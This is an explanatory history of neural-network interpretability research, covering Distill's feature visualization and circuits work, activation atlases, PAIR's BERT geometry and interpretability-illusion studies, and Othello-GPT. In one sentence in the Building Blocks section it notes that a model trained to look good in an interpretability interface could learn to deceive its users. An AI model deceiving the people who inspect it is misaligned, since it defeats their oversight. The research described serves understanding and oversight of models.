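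Olah and Carter described good notation and visualizations as "improving the user interfaces for ideas". They said that explaining an idea well often means transforming it, which can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it. The essay's acknowledgments name Viégas and Wattenberg, visualization designers at Google, among more than twenty people who commented. But Olah and Carter placed the journal in an older design tradition, citing Douglas Engelbart, Alan Kay and Bret Victor, who all designed interactive computer systems to help people think.

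They also thought that people who wanted to do this work had no career path, because other researchers didn't count it as research. According to Distill's description of its purpose, people who did unconventional work often had to wrap it in a "proxy paper" to get credit. A peer-reviewed journal was supposed to solve that problem. Y Combinator's launch announcement, titled *Distill*, also expressed the hope that readers would "work directly with machine learning models" inside an article.

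### Images that excite a neuron

Training a network means adjusting its weights to suit a set of images. Feature visualization reverses this: the program leaves the weights alone and adjusts an image until it strongly activates a chosen neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explain the method in *Feature Visualization*. The program starts with random noise, calculates how fast the neuron's activation would rise as each pixel changed, and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it:

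new image = old image + step size × (gradient of the activation with respect to the image)

In the first layer of the digit classifier, the gradient for each pixel is that pixel's weight, as long as the unit is active. Repeated steps would turn pixels with positive weights white and pixels with negative weights black. In deeper layers the gradient depends on the current image, so the program has to recalculate it at every step. The images in the article took 2,560 steps.

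Researchers can also choose a target other than a single neuron. DeepDream, which grew out of Mordvintsev's experiments, squares all the activations in a layer and increases their sum, exaggerating whatever the layer already responds to. For most of their images, Olah and his co-authors chose a whole channel rather than a neuron at one position.

A researcher could instead look for the photographs that activate a neuron most, but a photograph contains many things that just happen to appear alongside whatever activates the neuron. In an optimized image, everything the program added is there because it raised the activation.

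The plain procedure produces noise full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron strongly but don't occur in real photographs. To get a recognizable picture, researchers have to restrict the image, which they call regularization. One approach blurs the image at each step or penalizes sharp differences between neighboring pixels, though this also discourages genuine edges. Another shifts, rotates or resizes the image a little before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The most realistic pictures come from adding a second model that has learned what photographs look like, but then it is unclear which parts of the picture came from the network under study and which from the second model.

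The article's main technical contribution was a way to adjust the image as a mixture of broad and fine patterns rather than pixel by pixel, scaled so that fine patterns did not dominate. The resulting images looked much better, but the team couldn't tell whether the method only sped up the search or also changed which image it ended with.

A clear image of what activates a neuron can still be misleading. One neuron's image showed eyes and the top of a dog's head. When the team generated several images that had to differ from each other, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the neuron generally confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a texture and color similar to dog fur. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and his co-authors concluded that single neurons are not necessarily the right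 units for understanding a network, and wrote that they had "almost no clue" how to choose better ones.

### Several techniques in one interface

Knowing what excites a neuron doesn't tell anyone what the network does with that information. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* addressed this in March 2018 by combining feature visualization with a calculation of each channel's effect on the answer. The reader sees a photograph of a labrador, with small pictures of the features the network detected in place of the channels' numbers. The effect of a channel on a class is approximately:

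contribution = activation × (gradient of the class score with respect to that activation)

Suppose the floppy-ear channel has an activation of 5, and each additional unit would raise the labrador score by 0.4. The channel then contributes about 2 to the labrador score. If each additional unit would lower the tabby cat score by 0.1, the channel contributes −0.5 to that score.

TCAV uses a similar gradient but combines it with a concept that a person has defined. Olah's team started from the network's existing channels and made pictures to find out what each one detected. The team could therefore find features that nobody would have thought to test, but they had to interpret the pictures themselves.

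The team used non-negative matrix factorization to reduce the number of items on screen. Their program puts one layer's activations in a table with a row for each position in the photograph and a column for each channel. It then approximates the table with a few groups of positions and channels that tend to be active together. A reader can take in a handful of groups, but any grouping loses information, and each photograph needs its own groups.

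According to the article's credits, Mordvintsev made the first interface demonstrations in 2015. Arvind Satyanarayan, a visualization and human-computer interaction researcher, created most of the final interfaces, with extensive design input from Carter. Satyanarayan and Olah wrote the text together and developed a "grammar" for describing which parts of a network an interface shows and how.

Satyanarayan and Carter contributed to the research itself as well as its presentation. Unlike a saliency map, the team's interface let a reader point at one hidden layer and see its effect on another. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" gives this as an example of how interface design can lead researchers to generalize a technique. It also borrows a principle from data visualization, that a display should not lead people to infer things that are false. This principle would matter even more if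 developers trained models to look good in such an interface, because a model might then learn to deceive the people using it.

Google released the team's code as a library called Lucid, along with notebooks that let anyone reproduce the pictures by clicking a button.

### The activation atlas

The interfaces in *Building Blocks* showed how the network processed one photograph at a time. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) set out to map everything a layer could represent. They ran a million photographs through the classifier and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They then used UMAP, a program that does a similar job to t-SNE, to arrange the million lists of activations on a flat surface with similar ones close together. They laid a grid over the surface, averaged the activations in each cell, and used feature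 visualization to draw a picture of each average.

The result looks like a map. In one middle layer, animal heads give way to fur, then to legs standing on different kinds of ground, then to beaches and open water. Each cell is also labeled with the class it supports most. The team used these labels to investigate the class "fireboat", which Giannandrea had also used as an example at PAIR's symposium. In the middle layer, the evidence for a fireboat included windows, cranes and water. The windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly, but the other evidence helped to distinguish the two classes.

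The team also compared pairs of similar classes, such as grey whales and great white sharks. One picture on the shark side looked like the red stitching on a baseball. They suspected that a single detector responded both to stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball".

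The researchers tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs. The patches produced the predicted wrong answer in about two out of five cases, or half if they could choose the best corner and size. The researchers noted that patches designed by a computer to fool networks work far more reliably, and that many comparisons of classes revealed no usable patch. Most of the data scientists in Kaur's study had missed errors that were visible in their charts. Here, a person found a weakness by looking at a picture and used it to predict a mistake. This is some evidence that a display of a network's internals can help an expert who is looking for flaws, although the experts here had also built the display.

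Like t-SNE, UMAP can give different layouts with different settings. A smooth path across the map, such as one from water to beach to cliffs, may not be smooth in the original space. Researchers also couldn't compare the atlases of two models, because similar features appeared in different places. And because the atlas averaged whole lists of activations, it didn't show how the network combined simple features into complex ones. The team studied this in its next project.

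### From Google to OpenAI

The group moved from Google to OpenAI during this work. The header of *Feature Visualization*, reproduced in lecture slides by Koop (2021), lists Olah and Schubert at Google Brain and Mordvintsev elsewhere in Google's research organization. Carter (2019) announced the activation atlas on Google's research blog as a Google engineer, but Neurohive's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes it as joint work by Google and OpenAI. *Zoom In* had six authors, including Olah, Schubert and Carter, and by March 2020 all of them worked at OpenAI, where their group was called the Clarity team.

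None of these articles gives a reason for the move, but the group's interest in safety predates it. *Building Blocks*, written while the team was still at Google, thanks Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, among others, for conversations about how interpretability relates to safety. It ends with the hope that interpretability will help people build "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems".

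### A curve detector, from weights to behavior

In 2018, Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights. The project focused on InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which has about 10,000 neurons. An overview on Distill proposed examining the neurons and their connections one by one. The journal published the results as a "thread" of short articles and invited outsiders to join the discussion in an open chat channel.

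*Zoom In* makes three claims, which it calls speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits that people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The evidence for the last claim was only anecdotal. The best evidence for the first two came from curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that each respond to curves at a particular angle.

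A curve detector gets most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before it. The network applies the simpler detectors at every position in the image, so the link between two neurons is a grid of weights, five by five in this case, one for each relative position. When Olah's team drew the grid linking two detectors for the same angle, the large positive weights formed a curve. The later neuron adds up evidence for small pieces of curve at each point along a larger one. Pieces that curve in the opposite direction have negative weights at the same points.

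A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how these weights lead to the neuron's behavior. Suppose a neuron that detects arches has a weight of +1 for small arches and −1 for small cups (upside-down arches) at five points along its curve, and a constant of −3:

activation = max(0, total for arches − total for cups − 3)

| Image | Total for arches | Total for cups | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
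| Complete arch | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Part of an arch | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Straight line | 2 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Cup | 0 | 4 | −7 | 0 |

If the team read the weights correctly, the real neuron should respond strongly to full curves at its angle, weakly to imperfect ones, and not at all to straight lines. Curves facing the other way should give the lowest sums.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in neuron 379 of the layer. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The categories matched different levels of activation. The team also drew artificial curves, some of which raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. As they rotated a curve, one detector in the group gradually stopped responding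 and the next started.

The weak responses were harder to explain. Strong activations are very rare because clear curves are rare in photographs. The team therefore weighted each level of activation by how often it occurred and calculated how much each category contributed to the neuron's average output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that average. The team attributed the rest to labeling mistakes and to images that activated the neuron by accident. Some images that Cammarata had marked as having no curve seemed to contain faint ones once the program highlighted what had activated the neuron. That explanation is reasonable, but the researchers were using a picture of the neuron's inputs to correct a test they had designed to be independent of it.

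A more demanding test was to build curve detectors without training. Olah says in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that the team wrote a small program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, following its understanding of the circuit. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) report in *Curve Circuits* that the handmade detectors responded much like the trained ones to artificial curves of many sizes and angles. This shows that the team's account of the circuit is enough to detect curves in roughly the way the network does, but it doesn't rule out that the many small weights they left out also do something.

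In later layers of the network, the team found separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. These pathways inhibit each other before they join in a neuron that responds to both directions. When the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right.

In a less tidy circuit, one neuron detected cars by responding to windows above wheels, but the next layer spread this information over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. The team called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons, since features such as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Superposition makes circuits much harder to read, because if two connected neurons each have five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. In 2020 Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of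 the network's 10,000 neurons quite well. Gorton (2024) returned to the same network with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features, and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features.

### The name "mechanistic interpretability"

Software companies usually distribute programs as compiled machine instructions, without the names and comments that programmers use to keep track of what each part does. A reverse engineer has to work that out from the instructions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares mechanistic interpretability to this work, with a network's weights in place of the compiled program.

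*What Is Mechanistic Interpretability*, which draws on the history by Saphra and Wiegreffe, says Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. Sizzltek's encyclopedia article *Mechanistic interpretability* says Olah wanted to distinguish the work from the saliency maps that dominated research on image classifiers. This account of the motive is secondhand, but it agrees with what Olah published. *Building Blocks* had called saliency maps a very limited kind of interface, and Olah began his 2020 talk by saying that interpretability research generally doesn't try to reverse-engineer networks.

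Unlike a saliency map, which changes with each photograph, a circuit is a claim about weights, which stay the same for all of them. The name also left out much of the research by human-centered groups, whether or not Olah intended this. TCAV can show that stripes matter to the class "zebra" without explaining how the network detects them, and a fairness tool doesn't need access to the weights.

### What came from design

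Design's influence on the team is clearest in how it searched for things to explain. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) arranges the connections between neurons as "small multiples", a data visualization term for a grid of small charts in the same format. It shows each neuron as its feature visualization because a picture is easier to remember than a number. For the curve detectors, the team made a quilt of photographs sorted by activation, and readers could click to see which parts of each photograph had affected the neuron.

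Looking through so many examples sometimes revealed unexpected features. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that the team found fifteen neurons that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other while working systematically through the early layers. These neurons may help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

Most of the tests came from other fields. The team showed a neuron photographs and artificial shapes and measured its response as the images rotated, which *Zoom In* describes as classic methods of visual neuroscience. Neuroscientists also criticized the work directly, and Brian Wandell persuaded the team to pay more attention to families of related neurons. The team took its goal from the comparison with compiled code, and writing the curve detectors' weights by hand resembles what programmers call a clean-room reimplementation.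 Machine learning researchers were already optimizing images to excite neurons in 2009, long before Google hired anyone to visualize networks.

The connection to PAIR was close but hard to measure. *Feature Visualization* thanks Been Kim, Wattenberg and Viégas for their comments and support, and *Building Blocks* thanks Wattenberg for detailed feedback, but neither acknowledgment identifies an idea that came from PAIR. The documented influence of design came through team members Carter and Satyanarayan. Carter had worked with Google's visualization designers on the Playground. Olah first presented the ideas in *Zoom In* as a keynote at VISxAI 2019, a workshop on visualization for explaining AI.

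### Pictures as evidence

The sanity checks on saliency maps had shown that a convincing picture can tell people little about what a network has learned. Feature visualization is less prone to this problem because the program builds the image from the neuron's own response. But people choose the restrictions that make the image readable, and, as *Curve Detectors* acknowledges, an image that excites a neuron as much as possible may not represent what the neuron usually does.

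Researchers also chose which results to show. *Feature Visualization* says its authors picked examples of random directions that looked interpretable, and the activation atlas article calls some of its comparisons cherry-picked. The interactive versions let readers check the results more easily than a printed page would, but readers still saw only what the designers had built.

*Zoom In* summarizes other researchers' doubts about whether networks contain meaningful features. Some argued that image classifiers rely mostly on texture. Others argued that readable neurons matter less to a network than unreadable ones, or that people had misunderstood the neurons that seemed readable. The essay also mentions a worry among interpretability researchers that their work was too qualitative to count as science. It replies that the discovery of cells was qualitative too, and that microscopes languished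 for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one.

That comparison shows only that pictures can lead to a science, not whether a particular picture is accurate. The tests are a much better way to judge accuracy, because blind labeling, handmade weights and the removal of a detector could each have shown that the team was wrong. But the team applied its full set of tests mainly to the curve detectors, which it had chosen partly because artificial curves are easy to draw. *Zoom In* says that some of the tests take a lot of effort for more abstract features, although those that use weights remain practical.

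Distill had intended the thread to include critical commentary by experts in neighboring fields. Its overview lists nine articles and no outside commentary.

### Distill's hiatus

On July 2, 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year break that might become permanent. The editors were all volunteers, and several had burned out. They had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, improving the diagrams, the writing and the scientific explanations, which was about as much work as writing a short article of their own. Reviews had since become slower and more like those of an ordinary journal.

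The editors also had conflicting duties. They might spend weeks helping an author and then have to reject the article. Sometimes they contributed enough to deserve co-authorship, but accepting the credit would have compromised their independence. They wrote a good share of the journal's articles because few other people had the skills and the interest, and critics saw this as self-promotion. The editors had expected conflicts of interest to become less of a problem as their team grew (Distill, 2018), but by 2021 they had held back several of their own articles to avoid looking corrupt.

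The editors also no longer believed that a journal would help interactive articles gain acceptance. They had found that open-minded institutions took good ones seriously wherever they appeared, and that publication in a journal did not persuade conservative institutions. They now thought the main obstacle was that such articles took a lot of effort and a rare combination of scientific and design skills. They recommended that most authors publish on their own websites, using Distill's free template if they wished. Olah's later work at Anthropic appeared on such a site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Distill never resumed normal publication, and its submissions page now describes the hiatus as indefinite.

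## Google's PAIR team studies the inside of language models, 2019–2024

PAIR's fairness tools dealt only with a model's inputs and outputs. From 2019, some of the same people also published research on the computation inside language models. Their papers list Google Brain or Google Research, rather than PAIR, as the employer, but PAIR's websites host the explanatory notes or code for most of this work. Viégas and Wattenberg co-wrote the first study and several later ones, and by 2022 both listed Harvard as their affiliation.

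### Grammar as squared distance

Google released the language model BERT in 2018. Its smaller version represents each word as a list of 768 numbers and passes these lists through 12 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each word's list using information from the other words in the sentence. "Bark" therefore ends up with different numbers in a sentence about dogs than in one about trees.

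Linguists draw the grammar of a sentence as a tree. In "The dog chased a cat", "dog" and "cat" hang from "chased", and "the" and "a" hang from their nouns. The path from "the" to "cat" has three links. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning at Stanford found that the vectors BERT uses to represent words reflect these distances. They trained a linear transformation, called a structural probe, that made the squared distance between two words' vectors roughly match the number of links between the words. The Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* is an introduction to the method. Hewitt and Manning asked why the distance had to be squared.

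Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) showed in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* why ordinary distance fails even for a very small tree. Suppose words A, B and C all depend directly on one verb, so each should be 1 away from the verb and 2 away from the others. A and B can only be 2 apart if they lie on exactly opposite sides of the verb. The same is true of A and C, so B and C would have to be in the same place, although they should be 2 apart.

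Squared distance avoids this problem. Each link gets its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and each word lies one step from its parent along the direction of the link between them.

| Word | Hangs from | Point |
|---|---|---|
| chased | – | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| dog | chased | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| cat | chased | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| the | dog | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| a | cat | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

The points for "the" and "cat" differ by 1 in three places, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared distance is 3, the number of links between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles, so a network could approximate this arrangement well by placing each word a random step away from the word it depends on grammatically, without using the structure of the whole sentence. This explains why squared distance is convenient, but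 doesn't show that BERT's training produced this pattern for that reason.

BERT's trees only roughly matched the ideal, in which every link has a squared length of 1. The average squared length ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation. Coenen and colleagues thought BERT might be representing something that traditional grammar leaves out, though the probe may fit some relations worse than others.

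They also found grammatical information in BERT's attention. A linear probe that used only the attention values between two words was 85.8% accurate at telling whether the words were grammatically linked, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Word senses as clusters

To study meaning, the team built a program that finds 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a chosen word and uses UMAP to map BERT's embeddings of that word. The map for "die" had separate clusters for three meanings, and the sentences in one cluster were roughly ordered by how many people died.

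Viégas and Wattenberg had warned that maps of this kind can mislead, and this time the team tested the clusters numerically. They averaged the points for each sense of a word, then assigned each new use of the word to the sense with the nearest average. This simple method scored 71.1 on a standard test, compared with 70.1 for the best earlier system and 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense.

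Coenen and colleagues conjectured that grammar and meaning occupy separate parts of the space, which would explain how one list of numbers could hold both. A trained projection that kept only 128 dimensions scored as well on word senses as the full 768, which fits their conjecture. However, a random projection to 128 dimensions lost less than two points, so keeping most of the word-sense information doesn't require finding a special region. Comparing the trained projection directly with the grammar probe gave better support, because the two seemed to use different directions.

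In the final experiment, the team joined pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach". The share of words whose representations were closer to the wrong sense rose from 2.4% to 8.2%. Adding a random sentence had no such effect. BERT's representation of a word apparently takes on meaning from surrounding words, even those in a separate, unrelated sentence.

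PAIR's website carried versions for general readers. In *Language, Context, and Geometry in Neural Networks*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues introduced word senses by asking whether the reader had ever eaten a hot dog with hot sauce on a hot day. They also released the map program as Context Atlas. The presentation was typical of PAIR, but the main question came from Hewitt and Manning, whose work Coenen's team called inspirational.

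### The Learning Interpretability Tool

In 2020 PAIR released a program that let other people examine language models. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes the program, which PAIR later renamed the Learning Interpretability Tool. Its developers included Wexler and Pushkarna, who had worked on the What-If Tool, and three researchers who had co-written the BERT study.

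The user loads a model and some test sentences in a web browser. One panel shows the sentences as a cloud of points, much like the Embedding Projector, using activations from a layer the user picks. Other panels show attention, error rates, or a saliency map of the words in a sentence. If the user selects a cluster of points, the program recalculates the error rates for those sentences alone. The user can also edit a sentence, or have the program generate variations, and compare the results side by side.

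In one example, Tenney and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative understood the word "not". They found 56 reviews containing the word, all of which the model had classified correctly. They then looked more closely at one, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The saliency map marked "not" and "ultimate", so they tested the effect of editing each word. When they deleted "not", the model rated the sentence strongly positive. When they instead changed "ultimate" to "worst", the model rated it mildly positive.

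Another example concerned gender bias in a model that had to work out whether a pronoun referred to a worker, such as a technician, or to someone else, such as a customer. When the pronoun referred to the worker, in occupations where fewer than a quarter of workers were women, the model was correct for 83% of male pronouns but only 37.5% of female ones.

The tool displayed more of a model's internals than the What-If Tool did, but it was still mainly for finding errors. Because it was designed to work with many kinds of model, methods that directly manipulate a model's parts needed extra code. It could also handle only about 10,000 examples at once.

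### Neuron 221

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues investigated whether individual neurons in BERT represent ideas that people can recognize. All seven researchers worked at Google Research, and six of them, including Viégas and Wattenberg, had worked on the geometry study. Like the Distill researchers, they looked at the examples that activated a neuron most.

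The team took 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. BERT adds a marker to the start of each sentence, and its last layer computes 768 numbers for that marker. The team used these numbers as a summary of the sentence and treated each one as a neuron. Neuron 221 seemed easy to interpret until they looked at sentences from a different collection.

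| Text | Sentences that most activated neuron 221 | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Quora | Questions about what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears mean | Song titles |
| Wikipedia | Stadium talks in 2006, an air battle in 1940 and a record contract in 2010, each starting with the date | Historical events, or sentences that start with a date |
| Novels | Characters producing a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie | Taking something out of a bag or pocket |

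To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the ten sentences that most activated a neuron. Others contained the ten that most activated a random direction, which mixes all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions. The remaining sets contained random sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were random.

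| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both people saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Most activated a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Ranked highest in a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

People saw patterns in random directions as often as in BERT's neurons, though there is no reason to expect a random direction to stand for one idea. Without that comparison, the gap between 80% for neurons and 14% for random sentences would have looked like strong evidence that the neurons have meanings. Across the four collections, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

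Bolukbasi and colleagues identified two main reasons why a direction in BERT's space can seem to mean different things in different text collections. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together within that region. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbors with something in common, but what they have in common depends on the collection. Similarly, someone who looked only at Norway's easternmost towns, which are Arctic ports, might conclude that "east" means "Arctic port". Portugal's easternmost towns are inland, near the Spanish border.

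The third cause was human error. One person found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets. The team also suspected that a few odd sentences contributed to the illusion, since one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when they removed the most unusual 10% of the Quora questions.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. For about 1.9% of the pairings of a neuron with a common word, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four text collections as the neuron's activation rose. The researchers therefore did not dismiss the search for meaningful directions, but they advised testing any interpretation on several collections.

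This advice applied to the team's own earlier methods, including concept activation vectors, and to the methods published in Distill. The study of curve detectors was less prone to this error because it also used artificial shapes and the network's weights.

### Illusions in activation patching

Mechanistic researchers took up the idea of an interpretability illusion and applied it to activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. To find where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower, a researcher can run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save one component's activations, and insert them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that component seems to matter.

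Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied a more precise version that changes the activations along only one direction, v:

patched activations = Colosseum activations + (p₁ − p₂)v

Here p₁ and p₂ are the positions of the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum activations along v. The method can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a component has only two activations. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, though the model would answer "Paris" if it were 1. Copying either number by itself has no effect. But if v is halfway between them, at about (0.71, 0.71), then p₁ is 0.71 and p₂ is −0.71, and the patched activations are:

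(−1, 0) + 1.42 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (0, 1)

The answer changes to "Paris", and the researcher may conclude that the model stores the location along v. But in ordinary use, the model doesn't use the first number and never changes the second.

Makelov and colleagues reported real examples of this in language models. They called it a kind of interpretability illusion, citing both the BERT paper and the sanity checks on saliency maps that Kim had helped design. Makelov and Lange did the work in the MATS training program, and their coauthor Nanda was already well known among mechanistic interpretability researchers.

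Wu, Geiger and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, had developed one of the criticized methods and rejected the label "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), they agreed that such directions would be common but regarded them as facts about how networks represent information. They also showed that Makelov's test, which removes the part of a direction that later layers ignore and checks whether the patch still works, could lead researchers to reject a good explanation. In a toy network that copies its input through one particular unit, even that unit's direction lost 80% of its effect under the test. They noted that some of the patches in a real model had produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, and took this as a failure to find anything. They still wrote that the criticism had "undoubtedly pushed the field of interpretability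 forward".

The two sides largely agreed on the geometry but disagreed about whether a pathway that becomes active only when a researcher intervenes is evidence about the model or merely a mistake by the researcher.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) was closer to the original warning about data. The researchers trained small language models on sequences of nested brackets and then simplified part of each model, as is often done to make models easier to study. Reducing that part to four dimensions left nearly all predictions unchanged for familiar arrangements of brackets, but the simplified model often made different predictions from the original on new ones. An explanation based on the simplified model could therefore fail in unfamiliar situations, where people most need to predict what a model will do.

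Later papers cite the BERT paper and use the same term, "illusion", which is good evidence that it helped spread this kind of caution. But the mathematics of the patching illusion shows no obvious influence from it. Friedman's paper is not fully independent of PAIR, because its authors included Lucas Dixon, one of PAIR's leaders, and Asma Ghandeharioun, who also worked on PAIR's later projects.

### A game board inside a network

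The researchers in the geometry study did not alter BERT's activations, so they couldn't show that BERT used the trees they found. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did alter activations in *Emergent World Representations*, but in a much simpler network. Viégas and Wattenberg worked on this study at Harvard with Kenneth Li and Hanspeter Pfister, and the other two authors were at MIT and Northeastern University.

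They wanted to know whether a network that only predicts the next item in a sequence memorizes surface patterns or learns something about what the sequence describes. Their example was the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change color.

The team trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as F4, with no information about the board or the rules. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To rule out memorization, the team trained another network without any games that started with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. When tested on games that did start with C5, its top prediction was illegal only 0.02%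 of the time.

They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at best, compared with about 25% at best on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe decoded a slightly different board from them, for example with one white disc turned black. If the network relied on its internal board, it should predict the moves legal on the altered board. They counted as errors the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, with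 an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

The team also used these changes to explain individual predictions, altering the internal state of one square at a time, measuring how much less likely a predicted move became, and coloring the board accordingly. For the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost always those that made the move legal. Li and colleagues called the result a latent saliency map and described it as a generalization of TCAV, from the human-centered group's earlier work. Both methods measure how an answer depends on a concept that people understand rather than on the raw input.

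### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT recorded whether each disc belonged to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. The earlier study had probed for black and white, which made the network's way of storing the board seem complicated and nonlinear.

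Suppose one activation is +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's:

| Disc | Current player | Owner | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine | +1 |
| Black | White | Yours | −1 |
| White | Black | Yours | −1 |
| White | White | Mine | +1 |

A linear probe can easily separate "mine" from "yours" but not black from white, because each color has an activation of +1 on half of the turns and −1 on the other half. A nonlinear probe can recover the color by combining this activation with information about whose turn it is.

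When Nanda and colleagues used the new categories, the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6%. They could also edit the board by simple addition:

new activations = old activations + α × (direction for "mine")

The number α sets the size of the change. This change flipped a disc with an average of 0.10 errors, about as many as with the earlier, more complicated procedure. Adding the direction for "empty" instead made a disc disappear.

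The experiment illustrates a problem that TCAV shares. A person looking at the board would naturally sort the pieces into black and white, but the network used different categories. Nanda and colleagues warned of "projecting our preconceptions" onto models. Their own account was also incomplete, because late in the game the network often settled on its legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. It may use shortcuts when few squares are empty.

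According to the paper, Nanda, then an independent researcher, discovered the linear representation, and Andrew Lee of the University of Michigan ran the experiments and led the writing. Wattenberg helped with "editing and distilling the paper" and contributed an analogy. The three thank Chris Olah for pointing out what the results implied about the broader idea that networks represent features as directions. So by 2023 Wattenberg, one of PAIR's founders, was working directly with the mechanistic interpretability community. The main discovery was Nanda's, but it depended on a network that Wattenberg's earlier team had trained and made public.

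Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. Some researchers call such an internal representation of the board a "world model", but what counts as one is still debated. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), which cites both Othello papers, addresses this question.

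### The essay on memorization

PAIR openly adopted the mechanistic approach in August 2023, in the interactive essay *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* In it, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) call mechanistic interpretability an "exciting emerging field" and use it to explain grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later suddenly starts answering new ones correctly. Wattenberg and Dixon were among the six authors.

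PAIR researchers started with a simple task, in which a network is given thirty 1s and 0s and must predict whether the first three contain an odd number of 1s. At first the network memorizes 1,200 examples using all thirty digits. But the training procedure also penalizes large weights, which gradually shrinks the ones attached to the 27 irrelevant digits. When the last of these fade, accuracy on new examples rises suddenly, even though most of the weights change smoothly.

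The essay's main example is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 5 hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The essay uses a clock with 67 numbers, but 12 are easier to follow. Each number is a point on a circle, so 8 is at 240° and 5 is at 150°. If a network adds the two points as arrows from the center, the result points halfway between them, at 195°. Doubling that angle gives 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

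The team built a network of five neurons that adds using this circular method, with only 20 adjustable numbers, or weights. They then looked for the same method in an ordinary trained network with 3,216 weights. Its weights rose and fell in waves, and when the researchers grouped the neurons by wave frequency, each group formed the same star-shaped pattern as the small network. The trained network was running several versions of the circular method and combining the results.

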